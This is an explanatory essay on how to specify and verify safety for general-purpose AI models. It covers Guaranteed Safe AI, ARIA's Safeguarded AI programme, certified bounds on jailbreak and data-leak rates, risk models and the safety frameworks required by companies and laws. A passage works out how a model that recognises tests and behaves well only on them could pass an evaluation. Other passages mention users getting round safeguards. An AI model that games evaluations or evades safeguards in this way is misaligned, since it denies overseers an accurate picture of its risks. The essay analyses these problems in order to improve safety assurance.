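The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, does not know what it will be used for, whereas a regulator of self-driving vehicles knows what the vehicles are for. One person might send the chatbot a photograph of a mole and ask whether to see a doctor, while another asks it to translate a contract or find weaknesses in a hospital's computer network. A regulator could apply the lesion tool's specification to the mole request, because a tester can still count patients and missed melanomas. A specification for the whole model is much harder to write, and all four parts present problems.

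### Four parts that no longer fit

The operating domain of a general-purpose model has no clear boundary. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes an ordinary evaluation as a finite set of questions on which testers sample a model's answers. Users can phrase requests in ways that the set leaves out. They can also write programs that call the model repeatedly and feed each answer into the next request, and there are even more possible programs than possible requests. Red teams, skilled testers who try to provoke dangerous answers, cover only what they think of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

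Attackers also make an average failure rate misleading, because they search for requests that cause a model to fail. The melanomas that a diagnostic tool examines are not chosen in this way. Suppose one random request in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions. If someone finds that request and posts it online, anyone can get the instructions, although neither the model nor its measured failure rate has changed.

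The measure is hard to choose because much of the harm comes from how people use the model's answers. The same explanation of a hospital's network could help a technician repair it or a criminal attack it. A tester can count dangerous answers, but the harm depends on who reads them, what they could have found out elsewhere and what they do next.

British regulators derived aviation's one-in-a-billion limit from a known rate of severe accidents, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by general-purpose AI models to support the threshold. Under the zero-failure rule, three years without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about one a year, at 95% confidence. This calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but companies keep replacing their models.

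The confidence level no longer holds if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a problem that evaluators of leading models now meet in practice. The zero-failure rule requires 2,995 successes in a row to support a limit of one failure in 1,000. Suppose a model fails in 1% of ordinary uses, ten times the limit, but recognises 99% of tests and never fails those. It would fail to recognise only about 30 of the 2,995 tests, so it would have a 74% chance of passing them all. If it recognised every test, it would pass however many were run.

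### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in the most dangerous systems. They propose a family of methods called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three components. The table applies these components to a hypothetical AI controller for an electricity grid.

| Component | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings | equations for power flow, the chance that each line fails, and the range of possible demand |
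| Safety specification | a precise statement of which effects are acceptable | fewer than one major blackout per 1,000 years |
| Verifier | a method of showing that the system meets the specification within the world model | software that calculates the highest possible blackout rate |

The world model lets engineers make claims about outcomes. Without one, they could prove that the controller never sends a command above a certain voltage, but not that the lights stay on. The verifier's result may be a proof that failure is impossible, an upper limit on its probability, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as more computation is used. Probabilistic model checking is one way to calculate this result. The paper also says that the specification should reflect society's criteria for risk, ideally decided by collective deliberation. This fits the argument for having a public authority set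 the threshold.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component. World models range from none at all, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited and models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people want. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2, and they consider a guarantee strong only from level 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it has left unchecked after a finite time.

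People are the hardest part of the world to model. The paper suggests listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them, without estimating how likely each one is. The lesion tool's model treats the nurse similarly, as someone who could either retake an unreadable photograph or refer the patient. This approach works well when people have few choices. But a chatbot's users can type anything and do anything with the answer, so for any model that is at all useful, the worst case may be a catastrophe.

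An uncertain world model also weakens the guarantee over time. Suppose the model has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe within the model for *n* steps. The paper's formula then gives this lower limit on the probability that the system is safe in reality:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

The result is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. A grid controller that acted once a second would reach 10,000 steps in under three hours. It might well stay safe for longer, but the proof would no longer give much assurance of that.

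One of the paper's examples is a medical agent that diagnoses diseases "precisely" and recommends treatment. The agent's world model would describe the human body and the environmental factors behind disease. The example is only a sketch, but its specification is written in ordinary words and has no threshold. A trial of the lesion tool on real patients needs no model of the body, because it measures the tool's performance on those patients directly.

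### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults in the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the essay cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If proofs eliminated all of the software risk, the failure rate would fall from about 50% to 40%.

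Biology is even harder to simulate. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, so according to the essay, there is no near-term prospect of proving by simulation that a new virus is harmless. Even a perfect simulator would need accurate data about the body's starting state. The effects of misinformation may be harder still to simulate, because a developer cannot know where a chatbot's answer will end up or whose mind to model.

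A commenter on the essay objects that it attacks something more ambitious than the actual proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues do suggest narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A manufacturer could approach that goal by checking each order against a list, without simulating people. This defence only partly succeeds, because the essay also quotes the paper's broader aim of bounding the risk of harmful uses for any sequence. Checking a list is much easier than bounding that risk, but it would miss new pathogens.

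*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, adds two objections. The first is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The second is that a world model only moves the problem, since someone then has to show that it matches reality. The speaker would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen, though he still wants formal verification to be used alongside other approaches.

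Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the claim that the world is too complex and gave three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then becomes weaker where knowledge is poor.
- An AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate prediction is possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

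The first reply is right, but an honest guarantee may be too weak to use. The second is less convincing. Proving safety is harder than planning an attack because the proof has to cover every plan that might work, not just one, and an AI system's ability to predict events does not give people a model they can inspect. The third is the strongest, since ordinary testing also assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. Its value depends on someone checking the assumptions, and a page of mathematics may make a regulator less likely to do so.

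Defining harm is a separate difficulty, as the paper acknowledges. To forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, engineers would have to predict what happens to the people who follow it. They could instead forbid advice that the model believes to be harmful, but nobody can read a model's beliefs reliably. They could also use a substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, but a capable system optimized to meet the substitute may do so in ways that still cause harm, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The paper responds that most approaches to AI safety require defining what is wanted, and that AI systems could help by finding cases where two candidate definitions conflict.

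### What Safeguarded AI dropped

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the main practical test of these ideas through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to its web page. In the programme's founding thesis of 2024, its first director, Dalrymple, planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI system act only within guardrails that the gatekeeper could verify. Researchers would build the mathematical tools, train AI systems that were easy to verify, and use one in a setting such as an electricity grid or a clinical trial.

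He hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. He reasoned that they would have grounds to cooperate if the method took less than 15 years to make humanity safe from rogue AI and delivered more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime.

The programme's aims have since changed considerably.

| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
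|---|---|---|
| Tools | models, specifications and proofs, mainly for AI that controls physical systems | a broader toolkit that includes software and hardware |
| Machine learning | train AI systems that are easy to verify | cancelled; £18 million moved to the tools |
| Demonstration | an AI controller or adviser in a critical physical system | cybersecurity first, physical systems later |
| Route to wider safety | international agreement to use gatekeepers | make society more resilient to AI |

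ARIA dropped the machine-learning work first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants for the main award would have succeeded, so ARIA stopped selecting a winner.

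ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications. The original idea was to show companies a much safer way to deploy AI than a general chatbot. This assumed that companies might keep the riskiest models from open use, which ARIA believes has proved false. First-round projects continue to their planned end. One of them, announced by the University of Oxford (2025), uses the model checker PRISM to seek numerical guarantees for AI that manages business processes.

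Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she adds a political reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

These reasons do not include a failed attempt to model the world, so the change does not prove the critics right. But a verified controller running part of a real grid would have been the best evidence against them, and the programme, which ends in late 2027, no longer plans to fund one as its main demonstration. Such methods are not yet common or practical for the most capable general-purpose models.

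Cybersecurity suits formal proof much better, because programs are systems of symbols. The obstacle has been the labor involved. ARIA's funding call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reports that proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or one to two lines per working day. AI may greatly reduce this work. In one benchmark of 12,504 specifications, language models produced programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. A small, trusted program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

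ARIA warns that even here a proof rules out only the bugs its specification covers, and the specification may be incomplete. The call therefore planned eight-week cycles in which teams build and verify a component for six weeks, and an independent red team then spends a week trying to break it. The proofs also don't cover attacks that begin by deceiving an employee or tampering with a supplier. Attacks on code alone account for an estimated 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million.

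A verified firewall could protect a hospital from criminals who use a language model, but it would not limit the information the model gives them. A proof that a program resists attack requires a description of that program. Anyone trying to prove that a general-purpose model cannot assist any attack would have to describe everything worth attacking.

### Certificates for a stated set of prompts

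Other researchers bound only how often a model gives a forbidden kind of answer to prompts (requests) from a defined collection. This much narrower task requires no model of society, and they can study the answers without analysing billions of parameters one by one.

*BEAVER* (2025) combines an exact calculation with sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Software can follow the most likely continuations, multiply the token probabilities along each one, and add up the totals for those that break a rule. Suppose continuations with a combined probability of 12% reveal a private address, 80% do not, and the software has not explored the remaining 8%. The true chance of a leak is between 12% and 20%, with no statistical uncertainty.

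The researchers called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an address from a leaked set of Enron data. They drew 300 prompts from a collection of adversarial prompts and tested five models. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the collection were risky for each model. The five ranges overlapped, so the test could not show which model leaked least. The 42% figure applies to one kind of adversarial prompt, and ordinary users would presumably see far fewer leaks.

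*Lumos* (2025) certifies behaviour under jailbreaks, text designed to get round a model's safeguards. For each of ten prompts, the researchers sampled 50 jailbreaks and calculated a range for how often the answer would be safe. The median lower bound was 57% for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and 77% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, both small models.

A regulator who looked only at the medians might miss Qwen's worst results. On three of the ten prompts, its upper bound was only 21%, so its answers were unsafe at least 79% of the time. A regulator who set a limit for each prompt would fail Qwen on at least three of them. On three other prompts, its range was 79% to 100%. The symmetry between these bounds suggests that, with 50 samples, the method could not have certified more than 79% even for a model that was safe every time. A low certified figure can therefore reflect too little evidence rather than bad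 behaviour.

The probability of very rare answers is harder to bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can choose from 100,000 tokens and writes 100 of them. It has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers, too many to check. If a tester samples 1,000 answers to one prompt and finds none that are harmful, the exact binomial method gives a range of 0% to 0.53% at 99% confidence. With no harmful answers in the sample, the lower end is zero whether the model is perfectly safe or gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 times.

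The paper's method steers the model towards harmful answers while keeping the lower bound on the chance of harm valid for ordinary use. In a simple version, if steering uncovers 100 different harmful answers, and the unsteered model would write each of them once in ten million attempts, the chance of a harmful answer on any attempt is at least one in 100,000. This lower bound is useful for proving that a model is dangerous, but a specification that limits harm needs an upper bound, which finding more harmful answers cannot lower. The paper also calculates separate ranges for two settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are, so a certificate should name the setting.

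All this assumes that someone can recognise a harmful answer. Testers often use a second language model, called a judge, to do this. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies the judges, using theorems that bound how often a trained system will be wrong on new cases from the same source. Each certificate applies to one collection of prompts and the model that answered them. A developer who replaces that model needs a new certificate, even if the judge has not changed.

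As with melanoma detectors, a judge can have a low overall error rate and still be useless. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a judge certified to be wrong about at most 1% of answers could still miss every harmful one, so the specification has to set a separate limit on missed harmful answers. In one of the paper's datasets, a whole conversation is labeled unsafe if the user's prompt is unsafe, so a judge could get those cases right without reading the answer.

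### From a dangerous answer to a harm

To connect such rates to actual harm, a developer needs a risk model, which breaks the path to a harm into steps and gives each a number. Some numbers can come from tests, but most have to come from experts. These figures for cyberattacks on hospitals are invented:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| people who seriously try to use the model for an attack | 1,000 a year |
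| share who get past its safeguards | 5% |
| increase in their chance of success because of the model | 1 percentage point |
| additional successful attacks | 0.5 a year |

The third row is an increase because some attackers would have succeeded anyway. The total is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one additional attack every two years.

The uncertainties in the three estimates also multiply. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction, which gives a range from about one attack in 54 years to more than 13 a year. The extremes are unlikely to coincide, and if the three errors are independent, a factor of about seven is more reasonable. That still gives a range from one attack in 13 years to more than three a year.

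The model is still useful because it shows which number to improve. Testers can measure the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, at least for known kinds of attack, and cutting that share from 5% to 1% would reduce the estimated harm by four-fifths. But a risk model covers only the paths that someone has listed, so the total leaves out any attack that nobody imagined, however likely it is.

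### What companies and laws require

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

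The criteria include whether a company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so their thresholds are still properties rather than specifications. Some measured risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry become less careful together. Most companies also scored close to zero on finding previously unidentified risks, which are the most important gap in a risk model.

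The scores call for some caution because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which promotes the kind of risk management they were scoring, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also assessed what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what companies do. Inexperience does not fully explain the low scores, though they are unsurprising in such a young field. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

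Legislators have started to rely on these frameworks. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which then requires them to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, published in July 2025, companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. These are normally measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and companies must apply them with a safety margin. Companies may add estimates of risk, but the code does not prescribe a probability.

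California's law SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Its definition of a catastrophic risk sets a severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, but the law does not specify how likely such an incident may be. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation.

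| | Is a maximum probability of harm required? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | no | mainly the company; seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit |
| EU Code of Practice | no; companies set measurable tiers | the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | no; only severity has a number | the state's attorney general, largely against the company's own framework |

These rules have the same weakness as self-assessment of high-risk systems under the AI Act. A company can easily keep its promises if it promises little, and it takes more risk by publishing a precise framework than a vague one. A phrase such as "we may consider pausing" gives an inspector almost nothing to enforce. The EU's arrangement is somewhat stronger because a public body can question the criteria themselves, but that body has no official number to compare them with.

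### A ceiling on catastrophic risk

The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* wants the law to go further and ban artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds. He compares it with drugs, which companies cannot sell without such bounds. The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, but it is a weaker guide to measuring safety, because drug trials count side effects in patients who resemble future patients, and no trial can count catastrophes.

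If a government set the ceiling at one catastrophe in 10,000 years for each company, the zero-failure rule would require about 30,000 company-years without a catastrophe to show directly, at 95% confidence, that companies met it. That would take ten companies 3,000 years. A risk model would give an answer sooner, but if the uncertainty were like that in the hospital example, a company could choose defensible estimates that put its risk above or below the ceiling.

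Nobody can test aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours, but aircraft engineers have failure records for many components, and millions of flights would soon reveal a badly mistaken analysis. Makers of general-purpose models have neither safeguard, so defenders of a ceiling can't fully rely on the argument that aviation is safer for having its limit. If the law still required proof that a model met the ceiling, it would in effect ban these models until someone found a way to provide that proof. Dalrymple and colleagues might accept such a ban for systems above some level of capability, since they want developers of those systems to demonstrate quantitative guarantees. Legislators should then debate the measure as a ban, weighing its advantages and disadvantages, rather than pass it as a technical standard.

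A published ceiling could still be worthwhile without direct measurement because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, an explicit figure makes any later weakening visible. The nuclear regulator's limit on core damage may be the most practical precedent for how to make such a ceiling checkable.

For a general-purpose model, a public authority could similarly set a ceiling on how often expert attackers get dangerous help. It might require that at most 1% of attack attempts succeed, at 95% confidence. An independent red team would choose the attempts and keep them secret from the developer. A run of 299 failed attempts would be enough if the authority drew them at random from a defined range of attacks. Attackers would soon move outside that range, so the authority would have to update it and repeat the test. It should also publish the risk model that connects the 1% to the ceiling, so that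 after an incident investigators can see which estimate was wrong.
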